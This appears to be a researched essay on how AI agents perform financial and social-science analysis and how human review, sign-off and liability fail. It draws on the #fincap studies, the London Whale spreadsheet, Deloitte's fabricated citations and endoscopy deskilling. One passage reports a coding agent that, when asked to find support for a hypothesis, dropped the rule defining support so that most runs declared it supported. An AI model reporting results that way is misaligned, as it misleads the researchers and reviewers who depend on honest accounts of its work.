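Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the #fincap instructions to an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ran it 158 times. The trades were confidential, so the agent wrote code from a description of the data, and the researchers ran the code on their own computers. The runs differed because a language model's output is partly random.

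The researchers used the Anderson-Darling test to check whether the full sets of AI and human estimates could plausibly come from the same distribution. They found this implausible for five of the six hypotheses.

| Question | Researchers | Median yearly change | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' share of volume | Human teams | −3.3% | −3.5% to −2.4% |
| Clients' share of volume | AI agent | −3.7% | All about −3.7% |
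| Market efficiency | Human teams | −1.1% | −6.2% to +0.5% |
| Market efficiency | AI agent | −0.2% | −2.7% to +1.6% |

The AI estimates were usually less spread out, though this depends on the measure. The range covering the middle 80% of estimates was narrower for the AI on five hypotheses, but the range covering the middle half was narrower on only three.

The clearest exception was the share of client trades that use market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. In a tenth of the AI estimates, this share rose by at least 120% a year. A reviewer could reject those estimates without knowing the true figure, because a share can't exceed 100% and so can't more than double every year for 17 years.

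To explain the differences, the researchers treated each analysis as a path through a series of forks. For market efficiency there were seven:

- whether to drop the opening and closing periods of each day (2 options)
- whether to exclude weeks in which contracts settle (2)
- what to do with extreme values (3)
- how often to take a measurement (4)
- how to calculate the trend (3)
- which measure of efficiency to use (2)
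- which time intervals to compare (5)

That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 possible paths. The human teams had reported their choices in a survey, and a separate AI process identified the agent's choices from its code. The researchers then replaced every estimate with the result of the closest standard path, which removed coding differences that the forks do not cover. After this, the middle half of the AI's estimates spanned a narrower range than the middle half of the human teams' estimates for all six hypotheses. On market efficiency, the medians moved further apart, to +3.5% for the AI and −4.8% for the human teams.

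The AI agent used few of the available ways to analyze the data. On market efficiency, it never adjusted extreme values, though 34% of the teams did, and it never dropped the opening and closing periods, though 24% did. Only 1% of its runs used daily measurements, compared with 32% of the teams. As with rebuilt valuations, agreement among its runs is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

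### How the choice of trend changes the answer

The choice of method for calculating a trend contributed most to the gap between AI and human estimates of market efficiency. The AI agent always fitted a straight line through the measurements. Among the human teams, 36% did the same, 58% averaged the percentage changes from one measurement to the next, and 6% averaged the changes in logarithms.

An invented series shows why this matters. Suppose a measure alternates between 100 and 125 from one day to the next, so that it has no trend. It rises by 25% one day and falls by 20% the next, which averages to a rise of 2.5% a day. Over 250 trading days, that becomes

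250 × (25% − 20%) / 2 = 625% a year

A straight line through the same numbers would be almost flat. Logarithms also give the right answer, because the rise of 0.223 and the fall of 0.223 cancel out.

The distortion in the real data was much larger. When Menkveld and colleagues averaged yearly percentage changes, the median estimate for market efficiency was −4.56% a year, compared with −200% for monthly changes and −23,000% for daily changes. The false trend is probably downward because many measures go up when a market becomes less efficient. Both papers attribute the problem to Jensen's inequality, a mathematical rule about averaging quantities that don't change in a straight line.

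Huang and colleagues scored each choice by multiplying its effect on the median estimate by the difference in how often AI and humans made it. Fitting a straight line raised the median by 2.22 percentage points, and the AI did it 64 percentage points more often than humans, which gives 2.22 × 0.64 = 1.42. The highest score from any other decision was 0.47, for a choice of time intervals.

In this case, the AI agent departed from common human practice and avoided a bias. In slides from June 2026, Huang and colleagues list "more robust statistical models" among the agent's choices.

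### Whether a departure from human practice is an error

Huang and colleagues define an AI error as a systematic departure from what the human teams did, without taking a position on whether such errors are right or wrong. They call avoiding the false daily trends a "benevolent" error. Leaving extreme values alone could be bad or good, since an extreme value might be a recording mistake or the most important day of a financial crisis.

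O'Donovan (2026), who discussed *AI "Errors"* at a forum in Singapore, argued that without a true answer, the gap could mean that the AI failed, the humans failed or the organisers' question was too vague. O'Donovan suggested separating clear mistakes, such as using the wrong units, from defensible choices that most researchers do not make.

O'Donovan also questioned comparing the spread of results from 164 different human teams with the spread from one model answering 158 times. A fairer human equivalent would be a single team repeating its work on different days, so some of the AI's consistency may come from the study's design. The agent also worked from one long prompt with no feedback, whereas real researchers use checklists and revise their drafts. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap between the AI and the best human teams, but only eight teams met their standard.

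Gao and Xiao (2026) partly answer this objection in *When AI Analysts Disagree* by comparing two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had 150 agents test six similar hypotheses on ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. All the Opus agents measured market efficiency by comparing price swings over short and long intervals, while 87% of the Sonnet agents measured how well one price change predicts the next. Running one model many times would not have revealed this difference, and firms that all rely on the same model would tend to choose the same methods.

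Some of the agents' disagreement involved no mistake. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by 4.6%. Both can be true. If 100 shares trade at $10 one year and 90 trade at $12 the next, volume has fallen by 10% in shares and risen by 8% in dollars. A reviewer can't tell which measure is right by checking the code, because that depends on what the person who asked the question wanted to know.

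Reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports, and many agents copied them without a clear reason. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. The #fincap teams also saw five top papers before their final estimates, so some of their convergence may have been copying too.

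AI agents sometimes use a wide range of methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Over 20 runs each, Codex used about as many different methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human teams' estimates.

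The researchers then told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, because it left out the rule for deciding what counts as support. Even without knowing the true effect, a reviewer can guard against this by having the rule written before the analysis and then applying it to the estimates.

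### Papers written entirely by AI

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated the writing of whole finance papers. They searched more than 30,000 signals from company accounts for ones that predict share returns, and kept 96 that passed strict statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,500 worthless signals would have passed by luck. The tests included a comparison with 200 predictors from earlier research, according to Penn State's *AI can mass produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

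Language models then wrote four papers about each signal, each with a different theoretical framework. One paper might attribute the signal to investors being slow to absorb news, and another to companies' production decisions. The statistical tests covered the signals but not these explanations. A referee who received one of the four papers would see a real pattern and a plausible theory, but couldn't tell from the paper that the same system had written equally fluent arguments for three other theories.

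Huang and colleagues note that AI-generated papers occasionally contain fabricated citations, which a reader can find by looking up the references. It is much harder to recognise a theory that the AI selected only after it had the result, though a referee can ask what else the theory predicts and whether anyone has tested those predictions.

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) also automates the choice of question. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code proposes a study of a government policy, collects public data, analyses it and writes the paper. Eleven AI models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code. The lab, at the University of Zurich, started the project because most policies never receive a rigorous evaluation.

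APE judges its papers in a tournament against articles from two leading economics journals. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), a Gemini model compares two papers at a time without being told which one an AI system wrote, and the order of the papers is swapped to keep it from affecting the result. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports 912 AI-generated papers and an 82.9% win rate for the human papers.

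AI papers won about one match in six against published work, but that rate measures an AI judge's preferences and is weak evidence of how many of the papers are correct. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) varied details such as the authors' gender and university, and found that a language model could tell better economics papers from worse ones but was also biased. A blind tournament removes those cues, though the judge could still favour a certain style of writing.

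*HLER* (2026), which proposes a system with more human involvement, criticises full automation for hallucinating hypotheses and doing too little to check whether a study is feasible. For example, an agent might plan to measure the effect of a tax with data that do not record who paid it. But human readers are scarce, and one economist spending a working day on each of the 912 papers would need about four years to read them all.

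Human referees also miss errors, even in economic theory, where a proof is either valid or not. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist at Emory University asked several AI models to check four published theory papers, each with an error that the economist had helped to find or correct. One error, in a paper from 1985, had stood for about 40 years. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since those tests, so newer models would probably do better. The economist already thought that a competent person working with a leading model could outperform current peer review.

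### When expert judgement deserves trust

When reviewers have no correct answer to check against, they often rely on their sense of what looks right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when such intuition is reliable. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement and Klein for studying firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often good, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether intuition is reliable, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

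Political and economic forecasting meets these conditions poorly. Over about two decades, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were little better on average than guessing, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

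Macroeconomic forecasting only partly meets the conditions. Someone who predicts next quarter's inflation learns the result within months and can practise many times. But the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, so an economist might see three or four in a career, with causes as different as a banking crisis and a pandemic. The feedback can also be unclear. If a central bank cuts interest rates because a recession is forecast and none follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the cut worked. An economist who rejects an AI-generated recession forecast because it feels too gloomy has had little chance to learn when that feeling is right.

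Company valuations are harder to check, because a perpetual growth rate takes decades to test. Listed companies have a daily share price, but prices move for many reasons. Suppose a share is 20% underpriced and the gap closes over three years. If the price also varies randomly by about 30% a year, the typical random movement over three years is 30% × √3, or about 52%. That is much larger than the gap, so the price could easily fall even if an analyst was right that the share was underpriced, or rise even if the analyst was wrong.

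Forecasters can do better when somebody scores them. In later tournaments, where most questions resolved within about a year, Tetlock and his colleagues found people who remained unusually accurate. An economist with a good record of forecasting quarterly inflation has earned some trust on that subject, but the record is weak evidence of how well they can forecast growth over the next 50 years.

### Judging the method without knowing the answer

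Defenders of expert review can reply that a poor forecaster may still be a good judge of methods. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can have real skill at some parts of a job and not at others, such as auditors who may judge unpaid customer bills well but signs of fraud less well. Matching a discount rate to the right cash flow follows the same rule for every company, and a colleague can correct a mistake the same day. A reviewer can therefore be right to reject a model's discount rate but be no better than anyone else at choosing between 2% and 3% growth.

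The #fincap results show that expertise in methods has limits too, since many qualified teams averaged percentage changes. But a reviewer can run the agent's code on invented data with a known answer. This tests the method without requiring intuition or knowledge of how market efficiency really changed. A series that alternates between 100 and 125 has no trend, so code that reports a rise of 625% a year fails the test. The test can't settle whether to measure volume in shares or dollars, because both can be calculated correctly.

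When several methods are acceptable, the reviewer can ask for results from all of them. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published studies. One AI agent listed the choices that each study's authors could have made, another discarded the invalid ones, a third ran the remaining versions and a fourth checked the code. The median cost was $56 per paper. A version supported a published finding if the effect had the same direction and was statistically significant. In two of the papers, no version supported the main finding. In another, 78% of the versions supported one of the findings. In one paper, 58% of the versions that used the original definition of the outcome supported the conclusion, compared with 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

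These percentages give every version equal weight, depend on an AI agent's view of which methods are valid, and omit any choice that no agent thought of, so they don't measure the probability that a finding is true. Gao and Xiao warn against treating them as automatic verdicts. The percentages are mainly useful for showing a reviewer which choice to argue about, such as the definition of the outcome in that last paper.

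An expert can treat a valuation in the same way. The small company from the earlier example is worth 1,667 at 2% growth and 2,000 at 3%. If the seller asks for 1,500, the purchase makes sense at either rate, and the expert can approve it without knowing which is right. If the seller asks for 1,800, the purchase makes sense only at the higher rate, so anyone who approves it is making a forecast about growth.

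## What happens when the people who sign off cannot judge

An expert who approves the purchase at 1,800 at least knows that the decision depends on a growth forecast. Someone who can't judge the model doesn't know what the decision depends on, but the firm still needs a signature. Past cases, most of them from before AI agents could build models, suggest that in this situation approval tends to become a formality, people rely on a trusted name, the skill of checking declines, and many firms make the same mistake.

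### A hurried approval at JPMorgan

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader in London took such large positions that others in the market called him the London Whale, and the bank lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank released its own investigation in January 2013, which it announced in its *Form 8-K* (2013), and a US Senate subcommittee published a 300-page report two months later.

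In January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office's VaR and the whole bank's VaR above their limits. The office hurried to finish a new VaR model instead of reducing its positions. The model's developer had never built one before. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, emailed "I approve" to raise the bank's overall limit until the model was ready.

The bank's model reviewers approved the new model at the end of the month. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trading.

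The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. One formula measured how much a rate had changed. It should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the two versions would give:

intended: (110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%

actual: (110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change looked half as large as it was. *Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) reported that the bank partly blamed this formula for the loss. The investigators thought the formula had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, but they could not say how much it had lowered VaR. The new model also used a different method, so the formula may not explain the whole fall from 132 to 66.

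The reviewers concentrated on the theory and on test results that the office itself supplied. They did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's, because they reasoned that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model anyway, along with a plan for the office to automate the process. The office never finished automating it. The bank's investigators found that the reviewers may have felt pressure to approve the model quickly. US supervisors' 2011 guidance on effective challenge was already in force.

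The reviewers could have become suspicious without advanced mathematics. If they had run both models on the same positions, they would have seen that reported risk had halved overnight although the portfolio had not changed. That would not have proved which model was wrong, but it would have given them a reason to open the spreadsheets.

Other measures also showed signs of trouble. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. One measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it turned out to be very close to the actual loss.

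The traders chose the positions and would have lost money on them under any VaR model, so the faulty model was not the only cause of the loss. But a limit protects a bank only if breaking it forces someone to act, and approving the model removed that pressure just as the positions were growing. In May the bank withdrew the model and returned to the old one, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the reported $67 million to $129 million.

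The formula error was a very common kind of mistake. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classified 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026, including this one, using public reports collected by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG). Formula errors, wrong entries and mistakes in moving data accounted for 71 of them. In 1995 the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign, which turned a fund's $1.3 billion loss into a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because of one wrong date.

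The harm depended less on the type of error than on what people used the spreadsheet for. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile British drinks company. A similar error in a Pennsylvania county led officials to discover about $330,000 of unexpected revenue. Thorne and Collins therefore recommend matching scrutiny to the importance of the decision, whatever the size of the workbook.

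They also recommend comparing results with an independent record, which people can do without understanding the whole spreadsheet. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com once sent a customer A$10.5 million by mistake and took seven months to notice, because nobody had compared the payment with the intended refund. The collection can't show how often such errors cause harm, since it leaves out errors that people caught in time or never traced to a spreadsheet.

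### Relying on a trusted name

People who can't judge a model may instead consider who endorses it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold investors the right to the payments in layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first, so the top layer could be fairly safe even if many of the mortgages were risky. Few investors could check how safe a layer was, and many relied on ratings from credit rating agencies such as Moody's. The banks that sold these investments paid for the ratings.

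Assumptions about whether loans default together can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a pool contains three loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if all three default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the loans always default together, because falling house prices affect all three borrowers, the chance is 10%, which is 100 times as high. An investor who sees only the grade can't tell which of these the agency assumed.

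The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official US investigation, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade that year.

Investors had some reason to trust the rating agencies, which had rated ordinary corporate bonds for decades with reasonable success. But that record was weak evidence of how well they could rate bundles of mortgages, just as an AI agent's record on revenue forecasts is weak evidence of how well it can value companies.

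Concern for its reputation can also lead an organisation to leave an error uncorrected. According to a 2010 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a Moody's analyst discovered in early 2007 that a coding error had inflated the model results behind certain complex notes by 1.5 to 3.5 steps on the rating scale. A rating committee decided not to lower the ratings, partly because it feared for the agency's reputation.

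An Australian case involves AI directly. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte, under a A$440,000 contract, to review the computer system behind its penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Letters that DEWR (2025) released show that a journalist contacted the department in August, after a welfare academic had noticed errors. The report cited one law book on five pages, and the book's supposed author confirmed that it did not exist.

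In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used AI tools at the end of the project to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against the sources. The team reviewed the output before using it, and the letter said that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". Six weeks later, in a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025), the firm's Australian chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The false references had therefore passed a check by trained staff before the client accepted the report.

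Deloitte also misjudged how far the errors went. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that the firm first said the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list, before somebody found an invented quotation from a court case. Fortune (2025) quotes Senator Barbara Pocock saying that a first-year university student would be "in deep trouble" for such mistakes. DEWR complained that Deloitte had not told it AI was the cause.

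These errors were much easier to catch than a wrong discount rate, because anyone can look up a book in a library catalogue. The case therefore shows people failing to check something they could have judged. A reviewer used to human drafts might look for a wrong page number but would have little reason to suspect that a book didn't exist.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a second review, which corrected the references and the case summary but left every finding unchanged. The findings may well have rested on other evidence, such as the team's analysis of the system's code. If so, the false references supported none of the findings, although a reader would have taken them as evidence.

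Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager writing in August 2026, lists similar cases at EY Canada and KPMG, and a second one at Deloitte, in Canada. In its summary, EY valued the worldwide market for loyalty points at over $200 billion and said customers had left 30% to 50% of that unused. Later in the same document, it valued the unused points alone at over $200 billion. Ghani argues that firms designed their traditional reviews to catch human errors and need stricter ones for AI. He may be right about invented sources, but an ordinary careful reading would have caught EY's contradiction.

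### Losing the skill of checking

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who supervise machines would lose skills they no longer used. Some recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the tool was on some days and off on others. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after.

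The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the detection rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomise exposure to AI, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed almost the same.

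Workload is harder to rule out. The later period included another 734 examinations with AI, so the doctors performed 1,382 in total, compared with 795 before. They may have had less time or been more tired.

The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised to find a larger fall in centres that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But a centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will tend to do worse in the next three anyway, so the pattern is weak evidence that skilled doctors are vulnerable.

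Doctors with 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. It seems more plausible that their attention changed. For example, they may have got used to waiting for the tool to mark something and searched less actively on days when it was off. If so, they might recover quickly with practice, but people who never learned the skill would have to learn it first.

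The tool may still have helped patients overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points while it was in use. If detection rises by 8.1 points with the tool and falls by 6.0 without it, a hospital gains overall as long as it uses the tool in more than 6.0/(8.1 + 6.0), or about 43%, of examinations. This is a rough guide, because the two figures come from different studies. The argument applies less well to reviewers of AI-generated models, who always need their unaided skill because their job is to catch what the AI missed.

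There is less direct evidence from finance. The closest example comes from accounting, where Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied a firm that had automated its records of buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants struggled to do the work themselves. The researchers concluded that workers and managers may not notice the loss of skill while the software is running. The study covers one firm, but the work is much closer to financial modelling than colonoscopy is.

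Fewer beginners may learn to build models. *The New York Times* reported in April 2024 that executives at large investment banks were debating whether AI would let them hire up to two-thirds fewer junior analysts. This doesn't show that skills have declined, and no published study seems to have tested whether analysts who start their careers with AI agents become worse reviewers.

If banks hire fewer junior analysts, the resulting shortage of senior reviewers could take years to appear. Suppose a bank hires 30 analysts a year, and one in ten stays and becomes a senior reviewer after ten years. If the bank cut hiring to 10 a year, it would save money immediately and still gain three new reviewers a year for the next decade. After that, it would gain only one a year.

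In one of the EuSpRIG incidents, staff at an Australian racecourse knew that a spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction that was not recorded in it. After they left, nobody made the correction, and the 2026 Hobart Cup was about 37 metres too short. When an AI agent writes a workbook, this problem may exist from the start, because no employee has ever understood the workbook well enough to know what needs correcting.

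### Many firms making the same mistake

Thorne and Collins point out that an AI-generated formula may be either right everywhere people reuse it or wrong everywhere, which can affect many firms at once if they rely on the same AI system.

Suppose ten banks lend against office buildings, and each bank asks an AI agent to value them. As in the earlier valuation, a building is worth 1,667 if its rents grow by 2% a year, but all ten agents assume 3% and value it at 2,000. A bank that lends 80% of the value then lends 1,600 and believes it has a margin of 400. Its real margin is only 67, so if the building's value falls by 5%, the loan is larger than the building is worth.

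While the banks are lending, easy credit may push up the price of offices, which makes the valuations look accurate. An auditor who compares one bank's figures with another's will also find that they agree. When rents fall short of expectations, all ten banks discover the problem at once. They cut lending and demand repayment, owners have to sell, and prices fall further. If only two of the banks had been too optimistic, the other eight could have gone on lending.

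Statisticians can measure how much protection comes from having many different banks. If each bank's valuations are typically wrong by 10% and any two banks' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the average across n banks is

10% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten banks and unrelated errors, this comes to 3.2%, because optimistic and pessimistic errors largely cancel out. If sharing an AI system raises the correlation to 0.8, it rises to 9.1%. With 100 banks, it would fall to 1.0% if the errors were unrelated but only to 9.0% at a correlation of 0.8, so adding banks hardly helps when they all make similar mistakes.

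In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. It compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before 2008. In October 2025 the FSB reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how firms use AI, including how much they depend on the same few suppliers.

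These are warnings, and neither institution identified a market that AI systems had already mispriced. Research at the Federal Reserve points partly the other way. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used language models in place of people to repeat classic experiments on herding, in which traders copy one another and ignore their own information. The models usually relied more on their own information than people do, which could make some price bubbles less likely.

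But the ten banks in the example made the same mistake without copying each other, because their agents reasoned alike. Traders who each follow their own judgement offer no protection against a flaw that those judgements share.

Firms can make the same mistake without AI, as the credit ratings showed. Each firm also has its own data and instructions, which could make its agents' valuations differ from those of other firms. But agents tend to use a narrow range of methods, and even models from different companies make overlapping mistakes, so buying from different developers would only partly protect the banks from shared errors. A supervisor could give every bank the same 50 invented buildings to value and measure how closely their errors match.

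### Who takes the blame

When an approved model fails, someone has to be held responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the blame often falls on a person who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

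One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators. A reviewer who relies on a workbook's "OK" cell is in a similar position if the cell fails to count broken checks.

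Thorne and Collins also point out that officials blamed several of the spreadsheet incidents on "human error", which identifies the immediate mistake but doesn't explain why nobody caught it. An error in the design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years, although many people must have had a chance to find it, and fixing the ventilation cost £16 million.

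Firms and their senior managers are sometimes held responsible, not just junior staff. After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan Chase replaced the senior managers responsible and took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved. It also cut Dimon's pay from $23 million to $11.5 million, stating that he bore "ultimate responsibility". In the Deloitte case, the firm refunded only A$97,587, less than a quarter of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

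Defenders of sign-off can reply that liability is useful even if it is sometimes unfair, because a firm that has to pay for mistakes will either check more carefully or refuse to approve the model. Suppose the serious error in the earlier example, which had a 1% chance of occurring, would cost a client $20 million. The firm that signs the valuation can skip the review, pay $1,500 for an ordinary review that finds 60% of such errors, or pay $30,000 for a thorough one that finds 95%. The table shows the cost of each option plus the firm's expected payment to the client.

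| Review | Total cost if liability is capped at $100,000 | Total cost if the firm pays the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Ordinary | $1,900 | $81,500 |
| Thorough | $30,050 | $40,000 |

With the cap on its liability, the firm saves money by signing without checking the model. If it has to pay the whole loss, it will choose the thorough review and refuse to sign for less than $40,000. On this argument, many approvals are weak because the signing firm has too little to lose.

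The rating agencies showed in 2010 that liability can lead to refusal, as its defenders would predict. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, removed a rule that had shielded the agencies from being sued as experts over ratings in the documents for a securities sale. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings. Because the SEC required ratings in the documents for some sales, part of the market stalled. The SEC was unwilling to accept this and almost immediately agreed not to enforce the requirement, so sales resumed and the agencies avoided the new liability.

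Liability also covers only the mistakes that people can prove. Deloitte had to admit its mistake because the book it cited did not exist. If a valuation assumes 3% growth and the company grows by 2%, the firm that signed it can reply that 3% was a reasonable forecast at the time. A firm that fears lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to check formulas and sources, but it may only collect enough respectable growth forecasts to defend the figure it already has.

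Who bears the liability also matters. A bank can respond to liability by giving reviewers more time, hiring better ones or paying for a second model. An individual reviewer usually can't do any of these. If the bank makes reviewers liable but still allows them only one afternoon per workbook, they can either accept the risk or refuse to sign, and those who refuse too often may lose their jobs to colleagues who don't.
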